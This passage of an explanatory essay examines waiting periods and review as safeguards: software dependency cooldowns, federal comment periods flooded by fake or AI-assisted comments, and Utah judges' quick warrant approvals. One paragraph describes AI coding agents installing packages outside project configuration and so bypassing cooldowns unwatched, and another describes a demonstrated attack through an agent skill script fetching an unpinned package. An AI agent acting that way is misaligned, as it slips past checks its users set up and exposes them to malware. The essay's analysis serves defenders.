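Automated tools can now do much of the inspection. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial on 91,949 packages from PyPI, about 2,500 a day. Each day, the detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms. Checking four or five alerts a day is a far lighter load than the one that overwhelmed curl's maintainers. The detector in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) took about 34 seconds per package, so one machine could scan a day's packages from the 37-day trial in under 24 hours. PyPI's staff confirmed and removed 219 malicious packages it found. Neither result shows how many malicious packages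 the detectors missed.

A package withdrawn from a registry can remain available on mirrors, which are copies of the registry that others maintain and some organisations install from. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* identified more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirrors of PyPI. A developer who uses such a mirror could wait and still install a package that PyPI had already deleted. Schneider adds that pip, Python's standard installer, can't apply its delay if the mirror doesn't supply upload times, and then installs new releases without warning.

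In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (2026), Cal Paterson argues that a cooldown works because other people, who didn't configure one, install a malicious release first and get hacked. Once they notice, the registry withdraws the release, and those who waited are safe. Paterson thinks a cooldown may be sensible for one person but is indefensible as a standard for everyone.

Woodruff replied that people who wait are relying on security companies, which are "financially incentivized to find malware as quickly as possible". He also thought that some developers would always install the newest versions, whatever the standard advice. A reader of Brockmeier's article noted that Paterson's criticism would also apply to anyone who stays on an old, stable version while others discover the bugs in the new one.

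The evidence from 2026 only partly supports Woodruff. Socket's scanner flagged the package behind the axios attack before any victim could have installed it through axios. StepSecurity also credits an AI package analyser, but its other source was a network monitor that detected axios making suspicious connections, so monitored projects had already installed it. The xinference and TanStack removals followed reports from users and the wider community. If everyone waited, scanners would still work, but these other warnings would come later or not at all.

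### A queue at the registry

Paterson would rather have the registry impose the waiting period. Maintainers would upload releases as before, but the registry would hold each one for some days before offering it to the public. In the meantime, scanners would examine the release, volunteers could test it and anyone could view the changes. The Linux distribution Debian has long done something similar, holding a new package for two to ten days before it enters the "testing" version.

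This would answer the free-rider objection, because nobody would install the release unknowingly during the wait. It would also protect people who never configured a cooldown or who bypassed one by accident. Paterson gives the example of a developer whose project has a cooldown but who installs the Python package LiteLLM with a single command outside the project. In March 2026, that command could have installed malware.

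A queue would also make stolen credentials less useful. The registry would notify all of a package's maintainers that a release was waiting, and one of them might reply that none of them had made it. A cooldown gives maintainers the same time to object but doesn't alert them.

Woodruff agreed that queues would be preferable, but thought it would be hard to take instant publication away from developers who are used to it. One of Brockmeier's readers pointed out that a programmer who needs a new feature in one of his own packages can currently publish it and carry on working. If the change has to pass through a chain of four packages, each of which depends on the previous one, a two-day queue would delay the last by eight days. Another reader suggested giving a queued release to anyone who explicitly requests that version, and holding it back only from automatic updates.

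Security fixes need an expedited path here too, perhaps more than under a cooldown. If the registry displayed the changes in a queued fix, attackers could study the flaw for days before users could install it. Debian's security team speeds up such fixes. Paterson also suggests selling faster review to companies in a hurry. The automated checks would still run, but a paid human check would replace part of the waiting time. The fees could support the registry's security work, while volunteers without a budget would wait the full period.

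As of April 2026, PyPI had announced no plans for a queue. Homebrew has come closest to having one. Its maintainers apply the delay once, when they update the recipe for a program, and a person reviews each version change. Homebrew doesn't make users wait again, because a second wait would further delay urgent fixes.

### Ways around the wait

An attacker who knows that targets wait seven days can publish malware that stays inactive for eight days. Datadog warns that malicious code that doesn't run at installation takes longer to discover, and that scanners find only the signs they have rules for. Schneider describes code editor extensions that behaved normally for months, gained users and then delivered malware in an update. A waiting period would still delay that update, but scanners would have to recognise the malware before the period ended.

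Attackers can also change an existing version instead of publishing a new one. Many projects build and test their code with scripts called GitHub Actions. They usually refer to an action by a tag such as "v5", which the action's owner can move to different code. On 24 June 2026 attackers took over an action called codfish/semantic-release-action and pointed 23 of its version tags at malicious code. Any project that referred to one of those tags would run that code on its next build. A cooldown that delays only new releases would not have prevented this, because the attackers changed existing ones.

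Developers can guard against moved tags by using a hash to specify the exact copy of the code they want. A hash is a long identifier that changes whenever the code does. But an update bot can undo this protection, because it looks up which hash a tag currently points to. If it does so after an attacker has moved the tag, it proposes the malicious code in what looks like a routine update.

An AI coding agent that installs a package with its own command, outside the project's configuration, can also bypass the cooldown, as Paterson's developer did. It may do this many times a day without anyone watching. Datadog notes that it is difficult to track which versions these agents use.

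Some agents also run skills, which are packaged instructions and scripts for a particular task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack through such a script, which researchers at SafeDep demonstrated in January 2026. The script installed a package without specifying a version. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong, because the package was harmless or didn't exist yet. The attacker could later publish a malicious version, and the script would fetch it on its next run. A cooldown in the installer that fetches the package might help, but a waiting period for the skill itself would not, since the skill's own files never change.

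### Faster scanners and faster attackers

In the axios case, Socket's scanner detected the malicious releases in six minutes, but they stayed online for about three hours, which suggests that detection is no longer the slowest step. If registries suspended packages as soon as a scanner flagged them, a wait much shorter than several days could be safe. In the PyPI trial, though, nearly half of the alarms were false, so automatic suspension would also have held up harmless packages. That may be acceptable if a person checks the suspended packages within hours and releases the harmless ones.

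For now, the right minimum wait depends on how quickly registries respond to attacks. VS Code's two-hour wait would have protected users from the 18-minute attack on Nx Console, but not from the one on axios. Datadog calculates that twelve hours would have been enough for the axios attack and for an attack on the Nx packages in August 2025, but it treats this as an aggressive lower bound and recommends a week. Datadog, Socket and StepSecurity all sell security tools, so they benefit if people believe that time for scanning is valuable.

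Delaying an update is riskier when attackers can exploit flaws faster. One of Brockmeier's readers pointed out that a language model can quickly identify the flaw a published change repairs and write an attack that exploits it. Another replied that many flaws don't need immediate repair, because attackers may find it worthwhile to probe only 1% of websites a day. At that rate they would reach 7% of sites during a seven-day wait. If AI let them probe 20% a day, they would reach every site in five days.

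In the cost example, suppose faster exploitation triples the cost of a day's delay from 2 to 6, and security fixes are not exempt. With Santos-Grueiro's releases, a one-day wait then costs about 18, a three-day wait about 20 and a seven-day wait about 44, so the best of the three falls from three days to one. A reliable exemption removes most of the extra cost, and ordinary updates can wait as long as before. Faster exploitation is therefore a stronger reason to improve the expedited path for security fixes than to shorten the wait for all updates.

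AI could also help attackers write malware that scanners take longer to recognise, which would require a longer waiting period. The attacks discovered in 2026 show no sign of this so far, but well-hidden attacks would take longest to appear in the figures.

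## Public comment periods on proposed regulations

A cooldown on software updates works largely because scanners can check each new release during the wait. A US federal agency also has to wait before acting on a proposed regulation, but people do the checking. They have to find the proposal, work out how it would affect them and submit comments, which the agency's staff then have to read.

Lawyers call this process notice-and-comment rulemaking, and it contains all three kinds of friction. Drafting a rule takes labour, and so does writing a comment on it. The agency has to wait while the public comments, and then wait again after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. The agency also depends on others, because a White House office reviews the more important rules and people harmed by a rule can challenge it in court.

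### Required and customary periods

The basic law is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Under section 553, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, an agency must publish notice of its proposal, let interested persons submit written views, consider those views and briefly explain the final rule. The section sets no minimum length for the comment period, but it requires at least thirty days between a final rule's publication and its effective date.

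The usual sixty-day comment period comes from *Executive Order 12866*, which President Clinton signed in 1993 and President Trump amended in February 2025. Under the order, agencies should allow at least sixty days "in most cases". A 2011 order has similar wording (Federal Register, 2011). But the 1993 order governs only how the executive branch manages itself, and nobody can enforce it in court.

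| Period | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Comment window | 60 days in most cases | Customary; the law requires a chance to comment but sets no length |
| White House review of significant rules | Up to 90 days, plus extensions | A limit on the reviewers, not enforceable in court |
| Gap before a final rule takes effect | At least 30 days | Required, with exceptions |
| Gap before a major rule takes effect | At least 60 days | Required by the Congressional Review Act |

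Agencies sometimes fail to meet even the required periods. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Energy and Treasury departments could have met the sixty-day requirement for more of their major rules if they had routinely allowed extra time for Congress to receive them.

*How Long Is Long Enough?* (Layne, 2025) describes how thirty days became an informal minimum for comment periods. In 1994, a government advisory body urged Congress to write that minimum into the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Congress did not, but in 2019 the Supreme Court still called thirty days "the APA minimum".

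Agencies have recently used this freedom to shorten comment periods. The housing department's own regulations provide for at least sixty days, but in January 2026 it allowed only thirty for a proposal to remove its rules on disparate impact, which concern policies with discriminatory effects, whatever their intent. *Shortened Public Comment Periods* (Williams, 2026), an article for a housing advocacy group, lists similar thirty-day periods at the homeland security department and the consumer finance bureau.

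An agency can also skip notice and comment if it finds good cause to consider them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). According to Williams, a White House memo of October 2025 told agencies to use this exception, where appropriate, to repeal rules the administration considers "facially unlawful". *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (Iafolla and Slowey, 2025) describes an order that loosened water limits on showerheads and declared that no comment period was necessary. These accounts attribute the shortcuts to the administration's haste, not to AI.

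### What the window is for

People learn from the notice that a change is coming, and the comment period gives them time to gather evidence about it. Suppose an agency proposes that bakeries install a new dust filter within six months. A supplier writes that the only two manufacturers need fourteen months to deliver. The agency's engineers may not have known this, and they can still change the deadline.

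The comment also enters the administrative record, the file a court examines if someone challenges the rule. If the agency keeps the six-month deadline without responding to the supplier, a bakery can cite the comment to argue that the agency acted arbitrarily. Without the comment, the court would have less to test the agency's reasons against.

The agency has to consider "the relevant matter presented", not how many letters support each side. For this purpose the supplier's letter is more useful than ten thousand letters saying that filters are a bad idea.

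A fairly short comment period can be enough to stop a rule. On 29 May 2026 the Energy Department issued a direct final rule that would have put expiry dates on 21 parts of its regulations. Direct final rules take effect automatically unless someone submits a significant objection. According to National Law Review's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), commenters objected within the month allowed, partly because the expiry process would bypass meaningful public input. The department withdrew the rule four days before it was due to take effect. But it had also published a nearly identical proposal under the ordinary procedure on 29 May, so the objectors may only have delayed the change.

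### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging more for faster access. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. In 2021 the New York Attorney General reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

*New York Attorney General*, an Associated Press report (Arbel, 2021), breaks down the total. Broadband for America, an industry group, paid for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million opposing it. The investigators could not trace another 1.6 million comments, which also opposed repeal.

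The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per fake comment. It hired companies called lead generators to recruit supporters with offers such as gift cards, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Instead, the companies used names and addresses they already had and claimed that these people had agreed to take part. One company used details stolen in a data breach.

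None of this required a language model. The student used ordinary software to submit comments under invented names, and the lead generators could copy the text of their comments. The effort of writing had therefore stopped limiting the number of comments years before ChatGPT, but mass-produced comments were still easy to recognise. Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* in 2021 that investigators caught the scheme because it was crude, and that AI would make it possible to generate convincing comments in large numbers. A Harvard student had already submitted close to 1,000 comments written by GPT-2, an early language model, during a Medicaid comment period in 2019, according to Tech Policy Press' *Fake net neutrality comment campaign a harbinger of automated disinformation to come*.

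The commission repealed the rules in 2017 although more of the fake comments opposed repeal than supported it, so the totals evidently didn't decide the matter. According to internal documents obtained by the Attorney General, the industry campaign was meant to give the commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for a repeal he already favoured.

Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, slightly more than the whole campaign had cost. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. She recommended that agencies block unauthorised bulk submissions, advocacy groups make sure they have people's consent, and lawmakers strengthen the penalties for deception.

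### The South Coast gas-appliance rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It is a regional body under California law, so the federal comment periods do not apply to it. In June 2025 its board considered two rules, 1111 and 1121, that would have set rising sales targets for electric heaters and charged manufacturers $50 to $500 for each gas heater sold. The district's staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years and estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths by 2053.

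More than 20,000 emails opposing the rules arrived through CiviClick, which advertised itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. An agenda item usually attracts fewer than ten comments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who ran the campaign, is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. He would not say who paid for the campaign.

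The emails looked suspicious to the district's staff. Several came from the same CiviClick address but appeared under different people's names. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff asked 172 of the supposed senders whether they had sent the messages. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three knew nothing about the letters.

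The district concluded that five replies were too few to judge the whole batch. The five weren't a random sample, because 97% of the people contacted didn't answer. Even if they had been, three out of five would be compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of the emails being unauthorised. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that the three might have forgotten.

He also denied that AI had written the letters in this campaign, though he confirmed that the company offers the feature to clients. He said the company contacted more than half a million people in its database, and he called the work gruelling. If so, about 4% agreed to send something. The campaign's effort went into finding these people, since the software spared them from writing. According to Planning Magazine, the district examined language patterns and metadata but did not conclude that the comments were AI-generated.

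The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five and sent them back to a committee. One changed vote would have produced a tie. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, and Klink claimed they had made a "massive difference". But almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and a board member who voted against them cited the cost to households. The record does not show how the vote would have gone without the emails.

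A similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area had a different result. According to Takemura, ten people denied sending emails that opposed air-quality rules there under their names. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported in October that regulators had recommended delaying the rules, which would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The rules survived in November, according to Sierra Club's *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026). The Sierra Club campaigned for the rules and credits its supporters for the result, so its explanation is not impartial.

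### More comments than staff can read

Suppose an agency has ten people who each read 60 comments a day, spending about eight minutes on each. In a comment period of 40 working days, they can read 24,000. If 240,000 arrive, they can read only a tenth of them in the same period. Journals and patent offices face the same overload.

The staff can keep reading after the window closes, because the Act doesn't limit how long an agency takes to decide. Reading all 240,000 comments would take them 400 working days, or about a year and seven months. To finish before the window closes, they could spend only 48 seconds on each comment.

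They could also read a random tenth of the comments. This would probably catch common arguments but miss rare ones. If only the filter supplier mentions the fourteen-month delivery time, there is a 90% chance that its letter won't be read. If twenty people mention it independently, the chance of missing all of them falls to 12%.

Older campaigns did less damage than these numbers suggest because supporters sent identical form letters. If 228,000 of the 240,000 letters have the same text, the staff can read that text once and spend half the window on the other 12,000. CiviClick advertises AI help with custom letters as an alternative to form letters. Once each letter has its own wording, the staff can no longer find the copies with a simple text comparison.

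A language model can group letters by argument instead. Suppose it sorts 239,000 letters into 200 groups and sets aside 1,000 that fit nowhere. Reading twenty letters from each group and all of the unusual ones, 5,000 in total, takes the staff less than nine days. But the model could misfile the supplier's letter in a large group called "too expensive". To check for such mistakes, the staff could spend one more day reading another 600 sorted letters at random. If they found none, the error rate would probably be below 0.5%, but that could still mean almost 1,200 misfiled letters. Grouping is much better than reading a tenth of the letters, but an agency that relies on it should let commenters see how the model grouped their letters and object.

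### Identity checks, longer windows, hearings and panels

Identity checks deal with fraud. The South Coast district is considering a secure portal and human verification for all submissions. Matching names to addresses would not have stopped the lead generators, who used real names and addresses. The agency has to contact the person named through a channel the campaign doesn't control. Even then, a resident who agrees to send a letter she hasn't read would pass. Verification also gives workers a reason not to report their employers' practices. An agency can reasonably require proof of identity before counting opinions, but it can judge the supplier's claim about delivery times without knowing who sent it.

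Allowing more time for comments on longer proposals helps the people who write comments. It does less for the people who read them, because a campaign also gets the extra days. Federal guidance already suggests 180 days or more for complex rules, according to Layne. Waiting can also cause harm, as with software cooldowns. If the South Coast estimate is right, a month's delay would lead to about eight deaths, as a crude average over the period to 2053.

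Hearings restore some of the effort that writing a comment used to take, because people have to attend in person. The Act lets agencies decide whether to hold one. At three minutes each, 160 people can speak in an eight-hour day, and those who work shifts or live far away are less likely to be among them. Organised interests can also recruit speakers. Before the South Coast vote, the gas utility and its allies encouraged mayors and other officials to testify.

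A random panel is a much better way to find out what residents want than the comments an agency receives. A survey of 400 randomly chosen people measures opinion to within about five percentage points, however many letters a campaign sends. But at the response rate of the South Coast check, the district would have to contact almost 14,000 people to hear from 400, and those who replied would no longer be a random selection. Paying people to take part would help. An agency would still need written comments, because a panel of residents is unlikely to include anyone who knows how long a dust filter takes to deliver.

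### AI help for people who could not take part

Federal proposals are often long and technical, and large companies hire lawyers to comment on them. Layne notes that people and small organisations without such resources are likely to suffer most when several major proposals have short comment periods. A language model could help some of them comment.

A tenant whose first language is Vietnamese might want to comment on the housing department's disparate-impact proposal. A model can find the paragraphs that affect her, explain them in Vietnamese and turn her account of being refused a flat into a clear letter in English. The department learns something new from the letter, which she probably would not have written without the model.

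Klink makes a similar argument for his own campaign, saying that CiviClick educated residents and made it easy for them to voice their concerns. Commenting is easier in both cases, but the tenant supplies the facts and approves the text, whereas three of the five people who answered the South Coast district didn't know that a letter existed. A rule against AI-written comments would exclude the tenant's along with the fakes. The district has no clear rule that excludes them, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI로 정부 정책에 영향력 행사...美 대기질 규제안 부결*.

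A model that helps her write may replace the details of her case with general phrases or make up a statistic. Readers who have seen thousands of fluent fakes may also skim her letter. Agencies could reduce both problems by asking a few specific questions, such as what happened, when and where, instead of inviting general views.

### When agencies draft in days

AI could also help agencies write rules faster. If staff can draft a rule in a week instead of a year, the public faces more proposed rules than it can read, as neighbours do when there are too many planning notices.

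Suppose a tenants' group has two analysts, with a combined 42 working days in a 30-day comment period. If a well-researched comment takes 14 days of work, they can answer three proposals. If the agency publishes 12 that month, nine go unanswered. AI might halve the work per comment and let the group answer six, but the agency could then publish 24, leaving 18 unanswered.

This problem existed before AI. During the Biden administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, proposed an unusually large number of major rules with short comment periods. Financial firms complained that they could not analyse them all, and two lawsuits challenged the comment period of one rule. The courts that considered the question used different approaches and reached different results. Layne proposes that a court reviewing a comment period consider how closely the rule relates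 to others the agency is proposing, how important it is, and how much the agency is proposing compared with its past practice. A court could then find thirty days too short for one of twelve simultaneous proposals, even if it would be enough for one proposed alone. The remedy comes late, though, because courts hear such cases only after the agency has adopted the rule.

So far, the number of proposed federal rules doesn't suggest a surge. Agencies published 126 proposed rules in October 2024 and 139 in October 2026, while the number of final rules fell from 275 to 234 (Leahey, *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed*, 2026). A surge may still come, since the administration's July 2026 plan lists a record 702 existing rules for elimination (National Law Review, *Trump Administration Aims to Eliminate a Record Number of Regulations*, 2026).

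White House review would slow a flood of proposed rules less than one might expect. It covers only significant rules, such as those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. Under Executive Order 12866, an agency may publish a rule if the review period runs out without the reviewers returning it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* lists a proposal on fees for foreign graduates' work permits as received on 20 August 2026, so the basic ninety-day period ran until 18 November. If the reviewers received ten times as many rules, some could pass unread unless officials extended the time. The reviewers are independent of the agency, but they work for the President, so they are not an independent check on a rule the President wants.

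A thirty-day comment period can be too short for commenters who need to gather evidence, even if they use AI. A small clinic could have a model summarize a 300-page proposal within an hour and write the comment in a minute. But to show how a new billing rule would affect its patients, the clinic may first have to record several weeks of appointments.

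## Judicial approval of search warrants in Utah

An American police officer who wants to search a home usually has to get a warrant from a judge, who doesn't work for the police. The White House officials who review new regulations lack this independence, because they work for the President who wants the regulations. To request a warrant, the officer swears to the facts in a written statement called an affidavit. The judge may issue a warrant only on probable cause, roughly a fair likelihood that the search will find evidence of a crime, and the warrant has to describe the place to search and the things to seize.

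Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1948 that someone with no stake in the investigation should judge whether the evidence justifies a search, because officers are "engaged in the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime". The person whose home would be searched can't object, because nobody tells her about the application.

A judge's review of a warrant application is often the only independent check on a search, because later challenges seldom succeed. In a study of 7,500 criminal cases in three states, defendants got physical evidence excluded in only 0.69%. Courts can also admit evidence obtained under an invalid warrant if the officers relied on the warrant in good faith.

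### From a visit to a text message

Officers once had to see a judge and answer questions before getting a warrant. In 2007 Utah's Supreme Court accepted a warrantless blood test because the alcohol might have left the driver's blood before police could get a warrant in person. Utah introduced its e-Warrants system the following year, and by 2018 more than forty states had similar systems.

The officer now picks a template, fills in the facts and submits the affidavit online. In some districts a prosecutor usually reads it before the judge does. The judge on call gets an email, a pager message or a text, opens the document and decides. The judge has to give a reason to refuse a warrant, but can issue one that the system has mostly filled in from the officer's words.

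The system records to the second when an officer submits an application, when the judge first opens it and decides, and when police serve the warrant. *Unwarranted Warrants* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to study 33,465 applications, including resubmissions, that more than 3,200 officers submitted to nearly 120 judges from March 2017 to January 2020.

| Outcome | Applications | Median review | Fastest tenth of reviews |
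|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 2 min 50 s | 57 s or less |
| Denied | 2,195 | 6 min 54 s | 2 min 33 s or less |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 6 min 32 s | 30 s or less |
| All | 33,465 | 3 min 3 s | 57 s or less |

Judges approved 93% of warrants on first submission and 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. They finished more than 10% of reviews within 60 seconds. Actual reading times must be shorter, because the recorded times include any time a judge spent editing the warrant or answering the phone.

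### How much the judges read

The median approved affidavit had 979 words. An average adult, reading nonfiction at 238 words a minute, would take just over four minutes to read it, but the median approval took less than three. Judges probably read legal documents faster than that, so de Figueiredo and colleagues also tested speeds of up to 650 words a minute, about the rate at which people scan a text for particular words. Many approvals were too quick for the judge to have read the whole affidavit even at that speed. The researchers concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the warrants they approved.

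They also found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

Judges who heard these results objected that many applications need little reading. Affidavits for blood tests on suspected drunk drivers, for example, are nearly all alike. Without those affidavits, the median approval time rose only to 3 minutes 11 seconds. Leaving out resubmissions raised the median by three seconds, and leaving out affidavits that closely resembled others lowered it.

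A better objection is that judges can skip the standard wording and the officer's qualifications. The researchers used a language model to extract the facts of each case, which had a median length of 465 words. An average reader needs about two minutes to read that much, so the median approval left enough time to read the facts and some seconds to think about them, but many approvals were too quick for a judge to read the facts at that speed.

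The low correlation between document length and review time is also weaker evidence than it looks, because interruptions can hide a real relationship. A judge who opens an affidavit at bedtime and approves it in the morning adds hours to the recorded time, and one approval in the data took 43 hours. When the researchers controlled for the judge's background, the type of crime and other factors, 600 extra words were associated with about one extra minute of review. Judges apparently did spend longer on longer documents, though they went through the extra text at skimming speed.

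Excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmissions, judges approved 1,863 warrants within a minute, even though the affidavits were about as long as the rest. One contained nearly 2,700 words of facts supporting a night-time search in which police would enter without knocking. The judge approved it in 46 seconds and would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish those facts in that time.

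### Errors in approved warrants

De Figueiredo and colleagues then read 231 approved warrants chosen at random, and another 40 that had been approved within a minute. They thought most were justified, but that several were unjustified or only barely justified.

In one case, police found a stolen gun under a car seat and asked for DNA samples from both people in the car, but the affidavit didn't explain what the DNA would show. In another, an officer traced child sexual abuse images to one internet subscriber and got permission to search everyone who lived at the address, citing only his experience with such cases.

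A judge approved a third warrant in 39 seconds. It allowed police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The officer had apparently entered the phone in the field meant for a place or person, and the judge let the system copy that entry into the warrant. The warrant named no owner, so it technically covered any phone of that description. The mistake probably did no harm, but a judge who had read the finished warrant would have seen it.

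These cases are examples of nominal approval, though the researchers didn't estimate how common such errors are.

### Strong applications or weak review?

A high approval rate could also mean that officers submit only strong applications. For example, judges would approve 93% of applications in a county where 7 of every 100 were weak and they rejected all 7, but also in a county where 30 of every 100 were weak and they rejected only 7 of those.

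Some evidence favours the innocent explanation. Officers want quick approvals and gain nothing from drafting an application that fails. The standard they must meet is also low. In a 2016 survey, 124 judges said on average that probable cause requires about 50% certainty.

Approval rates varied between judges, which suggests that officers were not submitting only clear cases, on which judges would mostly agree. Within a single district, some judges approved nearly all applications while others approved less than 80%. Former prosecutors were less likely to approve than other judges, which surprised the researchers.

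Officers seem to think it matters which judge reviews an application. Several told the researchers that they often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If they hold back mainly the doubtful ones, stricter judges see stronger applications and still refuse more of them. Approval rates would then understate how much judges differ in strictness, though this is an inference.

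Denials took more than twice as long as approvals. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges start out expecting to approve and slow down when something looks wrong. The system's design may contribute, because judges must give a reason only when they refuse, so a tired judge can save effort by approving.

The courts kept no copies of denied affidavits, so nobody can check whether those affidavits were worse than the ones judges approved.

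Even if officers did select their applications carefully, they did so partly because applying took effort. A Tech Policy Press essay on electronic warrants argues that the time and energy required used to discourage officers from seeking a warrant unless they were fairly sure of their case. Judges eventually approve 98% of warrants, so the prospect of refusal deters hardly anyone, and most of the remaining deterrence comes from the work of preparing the affidavit.

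Warrant applications in Utah rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in January 2020. The electronic system may have contributed by making it easier to apply, but it was already nine years old in 2017. Police also had more phones and online accounts to search, and a 2019 state law required warrants for more kinds of electronic data.

### A weakness older than the software

All of these reviews took place before officers could use a language model to draft an affidavit. Officers still had to write the facts themselves, yet approval was already quick and nearly automatic. Independent approval can therefore fail as a safeguard while the effort of writing an affidavit remains, contrary to the order the conjecture predicts.

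There is little evidence that digitisation is why judges' reviews are so short. In a study published in 1985, researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings, and the median took 2 minutes 12 seconds. That is slightly less than in Utah, although the two studies measured time differently. Nobody has comparable figures for Utah before 2008. The electronic system removed travel and paperwork, but the judges' part may already have been brief.

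Judges' limited scrutiny of warrant applications has little to do with technology. They hear only from the police, often from the same officers every week, and they review warrants alongside bail decisions and protective orders, sometimes at night. They also rarely learn whether a search found anything, so approving many fruitless searches doesn't prompt them to read the next application more carefully.

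### Police reports written with AI

AI has since started to reduce the writing as well. The Associated Press (2024) reported that a sergeant in Oklahoma City, who would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing up a search for suspects, had Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon, write a first draft from the audio. Such products mostly ignore the images because their makers consider visual analysis too unreliable. However, Fortune (2025) reported that a US immigration officer used photographs to generate a narrative.

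Small mistakes in such a draft can matter a great deal in court. Davis Vanguard's *Fair and Just Prosecution Warns AI in Law Enforcement May Breach Constitution* (2025) describes an example from Fair and Just Prosecution, a prosecutors' group, in which an officer sees drugs in plain view in a car. If the AI writes that they were in the glove box, a judge could rule the search unlawful. If the drugs were in the glove box and the AI writes that they were in plain view, an unlawful search could look lawful, and a reader would have no reason to question the report.

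One judicial officer did object to an AI-assisted statement. In October 2026 an Arizona state trooper arrested a man for drunk driving and disclosed that a tool called Truleo AI had helped write his account. Court commissioner Daniel Fenzel couldn't tell which parts the AI had written, and the trooper's original account wasn't attached. Fenzel wrote that he was "unable to determine probable cause at this time" and released the man, according to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*. The man still faced charges.

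The state's public safety department said that officers must check drafts against body-camera recordings and that supervisors also review the drafts (Hindustan Times, *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI*). But Fenzel noticed the problem only because the trooper had disclosed using AI. An officer who left out the notice might have had no trouble, just as people who submitted reports to curl did better if they hid their use of AI when asked about it.

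Disclosure is also hard to enforce. Axon requires officers to acknowledge the AI's role, but the acknowledgement needn't appear in the final report, according to Criminal Legal News. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they couldn't search for AI-drafted reports. After the Arizona ruling, the county attorney's office emailed police agencies about AI disclosures (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

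Police forces in England and Wales have been told since August 2026 to pause some uses of generative AI, including for court statements. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) links this to a Derbyshire detective under criminal investigation for allegedly using a chatbot to produce paperwork meant to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions are now under review.

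Formal rules are still sparse. The UK has no statute specifically on AI in criminal proceedings, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. In the United States, the National Center for State Courts' *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications* gives judges non-binding guidance on warrants that rely on AI-generated information.

These cases concern reports and arrest statements, not affidavits for search warrants, so any effect on warrants is an inference. An officer who can produce an affidavit in five minutes may request searches that weren't worth an hour of writing. The affidavits may also be better written even if the evidence is no stronger, and a hurried judge would no longer have clumsy or generic wording as a warning sign. But a drafting tool could also alert the officer to a missing address.

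More applications would also leave judges less time for each. At the January 2020 volume of 42 applications a day, Utah's judges probably had time to read each one properly. Ten minutes per application would take seven hours a day statewide, including about three and a half in the busiest district, which received nearly half the applications. If easier drafting tripled the volume, that district would need about ten hours a day, more than one judge's full working day.

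### What each remedy would add

Several remedies could make approval more than nominal, and they rely on different kinds of friction.

| Remedy | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for approval | Effort for the judge | AI can write the reasons |
| Random audit | A second independent reader for some warrants | Often comes after the search |
| Advocate for the absent person | An independent party whose job is to object | Needs lawyers and time |
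| Minimum reading time | Clock time | The judge can do something else |
| Published approval rates | No friction directly | Officers can look for lenient judges |

Requiring written reasons for approvals would remove the imbalance in which only a refusal needs explaining. A judge who has to name the facts connecting a suspect's DNA to a stolen gun might notice that there are none. But Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that some American judges already use AI for tasks from reviewing new cases to drafting final rulings. A model writing the reasons from the officer's affidavit would probably produce plausible ones even for a weak application.

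De Figueiredo and colleagues favour audits. A second judge might review all of a colleague's decisions from a randomly chosen hour, or a group including prosecutors and defence lawyers might discuss a sample of past warrants. The average judge in the study handled 281 applications over almost three years, so a 5% audit would cover about 14 of them. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take less than two and a half hours in total. An audit would work best if the second judge didn't know the first judge's decision. Audits could also tell judges how often their warrants led to the evidence police expected.

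An advocate would argue against the warrant before the judge decided, without telling the person whose home police wanted to search. Unlike a second judge, the advocate would have a duty to look for faults. Waiting for an advocate would risk losing evidence in drunk-driving cases, where it disappears within hours, but these make up only about a fifth of approved warrants. If each of the others took half an hour, Utah would need roughly three full-time lawyers, plus cover for nights and weekends.

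The researchers also suggest that a prosecutor or police chief approve certain applications first, and that panels of magistrates decide on the most intrusive searches. A prosecutor can catch legal mistakes but is on the same side as the officer, so only the panel adds friction from an independent party.

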